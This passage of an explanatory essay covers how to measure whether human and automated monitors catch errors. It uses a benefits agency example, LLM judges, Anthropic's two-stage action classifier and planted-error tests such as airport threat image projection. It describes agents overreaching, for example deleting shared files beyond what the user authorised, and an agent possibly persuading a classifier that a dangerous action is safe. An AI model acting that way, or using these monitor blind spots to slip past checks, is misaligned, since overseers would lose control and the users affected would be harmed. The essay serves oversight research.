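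There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because it is easy to judge whether an explanation was verifiable by whether it helped. A fair test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, then determine whether the explanations that save the most time also prevent the most errors.

Marking the line the system used on a payslip makes a misread figure easy to find, but not an omitted child or an outdated address. If the display shows only that line, the officer cannot see that the correct figure was two lines below. The officer needs to be able to open the whole document, and to have enough time to do so when the marked line looks odd.

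## Who checks the automated monitor?

An officer who opens a claim can check the decision against the documents. Checking the monitor is harder because its misses are among the 9,415 claims a day that it doesn't flag and no officer opens. This is the judge-of-the-judge problem, in which a supervisor who relies on a monitor also has to know how good it is. If the agency adds a second monitor to watch the first, it has to know how good the second one is too.

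In the example, the benefits agency's monitor catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones, but these rates are assumptions. A real agency would have to measure them, and they could change without anyone noticing.

### Estimating errors from flags

The agency knows at the end of each day how many claims the monitor has flagged. If *b* is the share of decisions that are wrong, then

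flag rate = 0.90 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*) = 0.05 + 0.85 × *b*

At an error rate of 1%, the monitor flags 5.85% of claims. Most of those flags would appear even if every decision were correct, so an agency that took the flag rate for the error rate would overstate its errors almost sixfold. Solving the equation for *b* corrects this:

error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

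With the agency's figures, the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Correcting for the monitor's errors matters most when what is being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At those rates, correction lowers a raw figure of 6% to about 3.3% but hardly changes one of 20%.

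The formula also turns small mistakes about the monitor into large mistakes about the system. Suppose the agency has the wrong idea of its monitor's false-alarm rate, which is really 5%:

| False-alarm rate the agency assumes | Error rate it calculates |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 6% | −0.2% |

An error of one percentage point either doubles the estimate or produces an impossible negative number. Negative estimates occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three human-labelled examples of items from outside it, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

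An agency could measure the false-alarm rate by having auditors check 1,000 random claims. That would give the false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and so the error rate to within about 1.6 points. But counting the wrong decisions in the same 1,000 claims would give the error rate to within about 0.6 points, without the monitor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a similar result from epidemiology, where a corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one. The formula is more useful when errors are common, or when people have already checked many cases.

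### When a failing monitor looks like progress

An agency that opens every flagged claim can measure the false-alarm rate from its officers' work, but it can't count the misses. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, perhaps because claimants start using a form that it reads badly. The table compares this drop with a real improvement in the benefits system.

| | Before | Monitor gets worse | System gets better |
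|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 495 | 495 | 497 |
| Total flags | 585 | 545 | 547 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 10 | 50 | 6 |

In both of the last two columns, officers get about 40 fewer flags a day and find 50 errors among the flagged cases instead of 90. The agency has nearly halved its errors in one case, but in the other it wrongly pays or refuses 40 more people every day. A manager who put the new flag rate into the formula with the old sensitivity would calculate an error rate of 0.5% and might well report a success.

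Reading the flagged claims more carefully would not catch the 50 missed errors, because they are in claims that were not flagged. A sudden fall in flags is a reason to check the monitor, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like good news. The daily total also varies by chance by about 20 in either direction, so the fall would take several days to stand out.

### Opening claims that nobody flagged

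To find misses, someone has to check unflagged claims, and the simplest fair method is to pick them at random. Suppose auditors check 300 and find no errors. By the *rule of three*, after *n* random cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 claims this is 1%, because at that rate a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

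The monitor catches 90 errors a day. If 1% of the 9,415 unflagged claims contain errors, it misses another 94, or about half of all errors. A clean audit of 300 claims does not rule this out. It also does little to distinguish the two monitors in the table, since the good one would pass 73% of the time and the failing one 20%.

A larger audit clearly distinguishes a working monitor from a failing one. If auditors check 60 unflagged claims a day, they will check 3,000 in 50 working days. They should find about 3 errors if the monitor is working and about 16 if its sensitivity has fallen to 50%. At 10 minutes per claim, the audit takes 10 hours of staff time a day, on top of the 29 hours officers spend on flagged claims. The agency would not have to wait the full ten weeks, because auditors should find an error about every three weeks with a working monitor and about three every two weeks with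 a failing one.

If the 3,000 claims contain three errors, the monitor probably misses between 2 and 28 errors a day. Adding the 90 that officers find among the flagged claims gives a total error rate between 0.9% and 1.2%, and a sensitivity between 77% and 98%. This estimate is much better than the formula's and requires no assumption about how good the monitor is.

Auditors can concentrate on claims that seem risky, but then they have to weight the results. In the earlier example, all 10 missed errors were claims with the new payslip. Auditors would find about seven errors among 300 unflagged claims of that type, but only about one error in every three audits of 300 claims drawn from the whole agency. However, they would look there only if they already suspected the payslip. A random sample can turn up problems nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to keep some of the audit random.

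Auditors should not know which claims the monitor has cleared, since they might defer to it as officers defer to the benefits system. Mixing flagged claims into the sample hides which ones were cleared. Auditors also need the original documents, not only the system's summary.

### A second monitor with the same blind spots

Random audits take many hours, so an agency may prefer to buy a second monitor. Suppose that, like the first, it catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones. How much it adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

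| | Errors missed by both monitors | Claims flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 10 | 585 |
| Second monitor errs independently | 1 | about 1,064 |
| Second monitor makes identical mistakes | 10 | 585 |

Two monitors would miss only one error a day if they erred independently, though they would nearly double the number of flags. If they made identical mistakes, they would be no better than one, but an officer might take their agreement on every claim as strong confirmation.

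Most real pairs of monitors would fall between these extremes. If both get their text from the same scanning software, and it misreads a payslip, both will compare the decision with the same wrong income. The useful figure is the share of the first monitor's misses that the second one catches, because the second's overall sensitivity doesn't measure these shared errors. Calculating that share requires a collection of known misses, which has to come from audits or complaints.

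Using different evidence can therefore matter more for a second monitor than being accurate. A monitor that compares declared income with employers' tax records might catch only 60% of errors. If its misses were unrelated to those of the first monitor, it would catch 6 of the 10 errors the first one missed, while a 90% monitor that works just like the first would catch none of them. The phone call gave hotline staff in Allegheny County a similar advantage over their risk tool.

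### Language models as judges

Many monitors are now language models with written instructions about what to look for. Developers call this *LLM-as-a-judge* and usually test these judges by how often they agree with human raters. Agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. The agency's monitor agrees with a perfect auditor on 9,495 of 10,000 claims, or about 95%, but a disconnected monitor that flags nothing would agree on 99%.

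Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured misses directly in *Catching One in Five*, using test conversations with their company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders by chat. A language model graded the conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with cart contents or order confirmation. Because the gate flagged nothing, the correction formula divides zero by zero and can't recover the true defect rate.

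The language model had noticed many of the problems, and wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, but the scoring form had categories only for understanding the customer, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice. The model marked 113 of the 114 as faults in tone. The gate did not use those scores, since it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A more capable model would have made no difference until someone changed the form and connected its scores to the gate.

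The figures come from one company's product and from test conversations, so they may not apply elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models detected few of the real errors in other models' single answers. They also cite a 2025 benchmark that compared language-model judges of AI agents with expert reviewers and found that no judge was best everywhere.

Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. This difference is 0.85 for the agency's monitor and 0 for a coin toss. A judge's error rates also depend on whose work it judges. In one test, two judges graded answers from two small language models, Gemma and Qwen.

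| Subject | Judge | Quality on Gemma's answers | Quality on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

On biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model and used them to correct the scores of both, one comparison confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. That result holds only if the judge's two error rates stay the same, and here they did not. The agency would therefore need to measure the monitor's error rates again whenever the supplier updates the benefits system, even if the monitor has not changed.

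### Standards that change during grading

Testing a monitor requires cases with known answers, which people have to supply. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed how nine people who build products with language models did this. Most worked with a program that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for those criteria, while the participants graded outputs as good or bad. The tool then kept the checks that best matched their grades.

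Grading changed what the participants wanted. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and several went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Another knowingly gave bad grades to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades.

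Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All nine wanted outputs without hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the program to leave the company out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check for the # symbol, which matched only one person's grades.

When they reviewed the checks' verdicts on outputs they had not graded, eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs the checks had failed. An agency that opens only flagged claims makes the same mistake, since this approach finds false alarms but almost no misses.

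The EvalGen study had nine participants and one short task, so it can't show how often people change their minds about what counts as an error. It used GPT-4, now an old model, but a better model would not stop people from changing their minds. A monitor's sensitivity of 90% therefore means that it caught 90% of what some group of people called errors at the time. If the agency later changes its view of what counts as income, it has to regrade some of its old test claims before it can compare this year's figure with last year's.

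### When human auditors disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a set procedure for settling disputes, and they treat the resulting judgment as the truth. Many uses of the correction make the same assumption, which is risky when errors are rare because a few mistakes by auditors can outnumber the real errors.

Suppose the agency's auditors wrongly call 0.5% of correct decisions errors. They would report about 15 false errors in the 3,000 unflagged claims, along with the 3 real ones. A failing monitor would produce roughly 18 errors too, so the agency might replace a monitor that works well. A second auditor could examine those 18 claims in about three hours and remove most of the false errors. Finding errors that the first auditor missed takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the claims that auditor passed.

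The ordering company used a second check of this kind in a later batch. The first round of review raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round tried to refute each one. The second round confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. Zhang and colleagues describe the process as "human-in-the-loop", so software may have done part of the reviewing.

If the rules don't say whether a one-off bonus counts as monthly income, two careful auditors may disagree without either making a mistake. A majority vote would hide this gap in the rules, so the agency could report disputed claims separately instead. Suppose the 3,000 claims contained 3 clear errors and 5 disputed ones. The monitor would miss about 9 errors a day if the agency decided the disputed claims were correct, or about 25 if it decided they were errors.

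If a second language model checks the first because people disagree, the two models may share a misunderstanding, agree with each other and both be wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* addresses this risk by testing its judge against human labels and reporting the remaining errors. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for a monthly total, but an officer relying on individual verdicts would have encountered all 24 errors.

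The human labels also validate the judge only on the kinds of cases they cover. The judge's error rate was 2% on one catalogue and 22% on another. An agency that tested its monitor on ordinary payslips would know little about how it handles the new ones.

### Anthropic's action classifier

Anthropic's March 2026 error rates for the Claude Code classifier show how hard it is to measure a monitor, even for the company that built it. The classifier is a Claude model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

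| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocks, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Its purpose is to remove false alarms. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage blocks, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones. As a result, the first stage had blocked most of the overreaching actions that get through.

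An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared files during a tidy-up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those. A random sample of allowed actions could settle this, but it might have to be very large. If one allowed action in 10,000 were dangerous,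 reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to find three.

Anthropic tried to keep the classifier from repeating the agent's mistakes by showing it the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own comments or the results its tools return. Otherwise the agent might persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. When Anthropic included the comments and results, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. Without them, however, it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The classifier and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may share other blind spots.

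In August 2026, Anthropic compared sessions where the classifier approved actions with sessions where users did. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Another language model graded the harm, but the announcement does not name that model or report how often its grades matched people's.

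If the grading model shared the classifier's blind spots, it would miss the same harmful actions that the classifier let through, and sessions with the classifier would look safer than they were. Choosing only flagged sessions can also skew the comparison. Suppose 10,000 sessions of each type contained six seriously harmful ones. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for classifier, even though both types were equally safe. Anthropic's result may still be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The company's own advice on safety tests is stricter. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that it recommends checking AI graders against human experts and stating the statistical uncertainty.

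### Where can the checking stop?

An agency can't add monitors forever, but it can base its checks on something other than another monitor's output. The most direct option is to check the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point to a test for AI agents that compares the database at the end of a task with what it should contain. For an ordering agent, this would show whether the right order was in the system without judging the conversation, though it would not show where an error occurred.

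The benefits agency could compare the incomes it used with the tax records that arrive months later. This comparison would reveal misread payslips whether or not the monitor had flagged them. It would not detect errors in other parts of a claim, such as who lives in the household, and the agency would learn that the monitor was failing long after the wrong payments had gone out.

Claimants can sometimes alert the agency sooner. They know their own wages and families without relying on the agency's software. Suppose officers correct every error the monitor flags, and 35% of the people affected by the remaining errors appeal successfully. Each day's decisions would lead to three or four successful appeals with a working monitor, and 17 or 18 if its sensitivity fell to 50%. In that case, the flag count fell by only 7%, which looked like good news, but successful appeals would rise fivefold.

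To use appeals to check the monitor, the agency has to record whether the monitor flagged each decision that an appeal overturns. It would still hear little from people who are unlikely to appeal and almost nothing from people it overpays, but random audits cover both groups.

Audits need checking too, but each further check can be much smaller. If auditors read 60 unflagged claims a day, a senior colleague could reread 6 of them without seeing the auditors' findings. The agency can manage this even if it could never read all 10,000 claims twice. But a senior colleague who learned the rules from the same faulty handbook as the auditors will make the same mistakes, so at some point it helps to bring in someone from outside.

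Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses the risks from its models and covers, among other topics, the automated monitoring of how its staff use Claude. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is open to the objection that it is circular. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, then reviewed the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits on what the models could do. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

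An outside reviewer can give that kind of mixed verdict, but its value depends partly on the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions. At the benefits agency, an auditor working this way would read the agency's account of its monitor without opening any claims. The auditor could find gaps in the agency's argument, but not errors the agency had missed.

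METR had better terms for its next review, which covered how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

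METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are fair objections to treating METR as a substitute for a regulator, but they cast less doubt on its particular findings, since close ties would more plausibly make a reviewer too lenient, and METR criticised Anthropic's methods. For the benefits agency, a national audit office could avoid most of these problems if the law let it choose which claims to check, read the original files and publish the results without the agency's permission.

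## Can planted errors show whether oversight works?

An outside auditor can check the agency's monitor, but the agency also needs to know whether its officers would notice a wrong decision that reached them. When errors are rare, the officers' ordinary work gives it little evidence. If an officer reads 112 unflagged claims a day and 1 in 940 is wrong, the officer sees an error about once every eight working days. An officer who catches 70% of errors still has a 19% chance of reporting none in a month, so the agency can't be sure that an officer who reports none is approving claims without reading them.

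Random audits can find the errors that officers miss, but slowly. To see how officers handled 50 real errors, auditors would have to read about 47,000 unflagged claims. The agency can instead plant errors, which it inserts on purpose so that it knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's experiment did this with 1,053 testers, planting one dangerous command for each. Planting is less useful for flagged claims, because 15% of them are wrong and rereading about 325 of them would turn up 50 real errors.

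### Rare targets are easier to miss

The rarity of a target also affects how well people search for it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in artificial luggage images made of overlapping, semi-transparent objects.

| Images that contained a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, people also decided much faster that an image held none. Psychologists call the rise in misses the prevalence effect. If it carries over to benefit claims, it is another reason to expect officers to miss a larger share of errors once the system improves.

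In easy searches, some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review experiments in which people had got used to answering "no target", and letting them correct their last answer removed the effect. It did not in harder searches, where people seem to demand more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms). Findings are mixed on whether rarity also makes people worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer mind wandering as another explanation, based on a study of 60 people.

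*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that the effect also occurs in professionals, in this case US security officers. The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. An employer who tests reviewers in a separate session full of errors may therefore get a much better result than the same people achieve at work.

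The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An officer who often sees misread payslips could still overlook a kind of error that turns up twice a year.

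### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in daily work for decades, through a technique called threat image projection. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other weapon and projects it at a random position into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It does this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. The security officer, or screener, presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
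3. A message immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. A screener who does not respond in time gets a message about the miss, according to Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.
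4. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often every six months. Under EU rules, a screener who scores too low needs extra training, and many airports require the screener to pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, with 1.2 million projected weapons and 728 screeners. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck, such as getting easy images. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

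reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the first half-year, each screener had to see 93 projections for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 projections. By the last half-year, the numbers required had doubled to 189 and 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324. More projections were needed because average hit rates had risen, which brought the screeners' scores closer together. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year.

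Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projection score went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. An earlier study had found such a link in one data set but not in another, so this much larger study is useful support. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. The projection score can be used to rank screeners, but a screener who scores 90% will probably catch fewer than 90% of real items.

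The covert tests also show that a catch rate depends heavily on how hard the test is. The odds of passing the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the simplest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere.

### Do people spot the tests?

A screener who recognises a projected image as a test can score well without being good at finding weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. A bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose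 items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

The flaws affected scores less than these percentages suggest. A follow-up with 83 other screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found that weapons at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to detect. It estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate does not cover unlikely scenes, which made up 26% of the images and may have been easy for a different reason.

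Errors are harder to plant in benefit claims, because an officer who doubts a payslip may phone the employer, and a fictional claimant has none. The most thorough officers would therefore be the first to uncover the test. The agency could instead reuse real, settled claims, changing one figure in the system's reading and leaving the documents alone. This would test whether officers catch errors that the documents expose, but not errors that only a phone call would reveal.

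### Do planted errors improve detection?

If people miss targets because they rarely see any, planting more might help. Researchers have had little success with other remedies. Forcing people to wait before answering did not help, nor did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed it out after students answered, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no noticeable increase in false alarms.

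A second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, as people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display. An agency that planted only misread payslips might teach its officers to check payslips but leave them just as likely to overlook a missing child.

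Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they tested planting as a replacement for double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram. One person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why. In the more realistic of two experiments, where the targets were faint blurred discs, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. The groups were small, with 13 or 14 initial readers. Becker's letters were unmistakable once someone looked at them, so being more willing to say yes did little harm. Many wrong benefit decisions are probably harder to recognize, like the discs.

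CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, doubts that projected images of weapons look real enough yet to change screeners' sense of how common weapons are. It also says that short bursts of projections, spaced further apart, work just as well as a steady supply.

Measuring detection and improving it require different amounts of planting. One planted error a day would make errors about nine times as common for the officer who reads 112 unflagged claims. If this makes the officer more alert, the catch rate may not last after the planting stops. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors very slowly, so they needed nine months for 100 cases.

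### What 35 catches out of 50 can tell

Suppose an officer at the agency catches 35 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of the officer's catch rate is 35/50, or 70%, but luck could have moved the result either way. A 95% interval contains every true rate *p* that fits the result reasonably well:

|0.70 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / 50)

This gives a range from 56% to 81%. With 140 catches out of 200, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%. A colleague who caught 40 of 50 might be no better than the first officer. If 20 officers all had a true rate of 70%, about one of them would score below 60% by chance. It would therefore be unfair to discipline anyone based on their results from 50 planted errors.

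The interval covers only luck. It takes for granted that real errors resemble the planted ones, which the following breakdown puts in doubt.

| Kind of planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread payslip | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| Missing child | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 70% |

If real errors are half of one kind and half of the other, the officer will catch about 51% of them, which is below the interval. The test gives no catch rate for a kind of error that nobody planted, such as an outdated address. The agency can partly correct for this by planting errors in the proportions its random audits find, but it can't plant a kind of error it has never thought of.

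A catch rate also says nothing about false alarms, but the agency can count those from ordinary claims, nearly all of which are correct.

The same method can test the automated monitor, and it takes little staff time. If the agency planted 20 wrong decisions a day, a working monitor would flag about 18 of them, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would flag about 10. But if sensitivity fell because claimants had begun to use a new form, and all the planted claims were on the old form, the monitor would still flag about 18 and the agency would not detect the drop.

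### Paying someone to look

Planted errors can also give a reviewer a reason to check carefully. The economist David Rahman makes this argument in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his model, a monitor watches a worker on behalf of a principal, who pays them both. Looking takes effort, and nobody can see whether the monitor has looked. If the worker never slacks, a monitor who doesn't look can report that all is well and always be right. The principal cannot reward looking, because the report is the same either way.

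Rahman proposes that the principal occasionally tell the worker in secret to slack, and pay the monitor according to whether the monitor's report matches the secret instruction. The monitor can then earn the full reward only by checking on the worker.

The agency's figures show roughly how large the reward has to be. Let *p* be the share of claims with a planted error, *s* the chance that an officer who looks will catch it, and *c* what the effort of looking is worth to the officer. Looking pays if

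*p* × *s* × reward > *c*

Suppose 1 claim in 50 has a planted error, the officer catches 70% of them, and the effort of checking a claim is worth £1 to the officer. The reward for each planted error caught must then exceed about £71 to make checking worthwhile. At £100, an officer who checks gains an average of 40p a claim after subtracting the effort. An officer who reported every claim as wrong without checking would gain £2 a claim, so false reports need a penalty. Charging £2 for each one would cut this gain to about 4p a claim.

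In the model, the principal can make arranged lapses as rare as it likes if it raises the reward for catching them to match. With 1 planted error in 1,000 claims, the reward would have to exceed £1,400 per catch, which few public agencies could pay. The argument also assumes that the monitor can't distinguish arranged lapses from real ones, that nobody reveals which are which, and that the principal keeps its promise to pay. Secrecy is easier with software than with a human worker, who might warn a friend, but officers can still tell each other what they have found.

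Rahman's monitor chooses whether to look, but the radiologists in the hospital study presumably did look and still missed 30% of the cancers. A bonus can't do much to help a reviewer who looks but doesn't understand what is on the screen.

### Practising on failures

An agency can also use known errors in training, where missing one harms nobody. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could look up the readings needed to check each diagnosis. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others learned only that it could fail.

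Those who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the relevant readings, but not all of them. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, most of the people who followed it had checked little. Experiencing a failure seems to increase checking more than hearing a warning does, at least for a while. A laboratory study of 24 people can't show whether the effect lasts through months of correct outputs.

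Feedback may also help, since the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after seeing their first results. Trainers could therefore show people the errors they missed, as well as showing them that the system can fail.

### Planting errors in an AI agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents to see whether users catch them. A missed canary would be a sign that the user's judgement is slipping, and the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They suggest testing the agent similarly, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. They have not tried either idea, and the airport results suggest that one missed canary is far too little evidence about a person. An employer might still reasonably offer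 a break after one miss, because a break is a minor step.

The most serious practical risk is that a planted error takes effect. A projected gun exists only on the screener's display, and Anthropic made its dangerous commands harmless even if a tester approved them. But a planted defect in a program is real code, and customers will run it if the reviewer approves it and the removal step fails. At the benefits agency, a planted refusal could leave a family unable to pay its rent. The agency should keep a list of planted claims outside the system that officers use, block payments and letters for those claims, and confirm every evening that it has removed as many as it inserted. If it can't do this reliably, it should plant errors only in copies of old cases.

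Even harmless tests can interfere with the work. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected weapon. Officers might likewise assume that a strange claim is probably a test and delay reporting it.

Staff may also feel their employer is trying to trap them. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, which gives screeners a motive to learn what the fictional weapons look like.

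Telling staff that planted errors exist, but not where, would remove much of the deception, and the test could still work. The screeners in Buser's study knew about the projections, and their scores still predicted how well they detected real weapons. The agency could show each officer their own misses immediately and give managers only team totals. Those totals would also be more precise than individual scores, since ten officers who each review 50 planted errors provide 500 results. Managers could no longer identify one very weak officer unless they first collected a few hundred results for each person.

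## What does the law ask of human overseers, and can they deliver it?

If the agency plants errors and finds that its officers miss half of them, whether it has to act depends partly on the law. In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. Neither law specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch.

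### Duties under the AI Act

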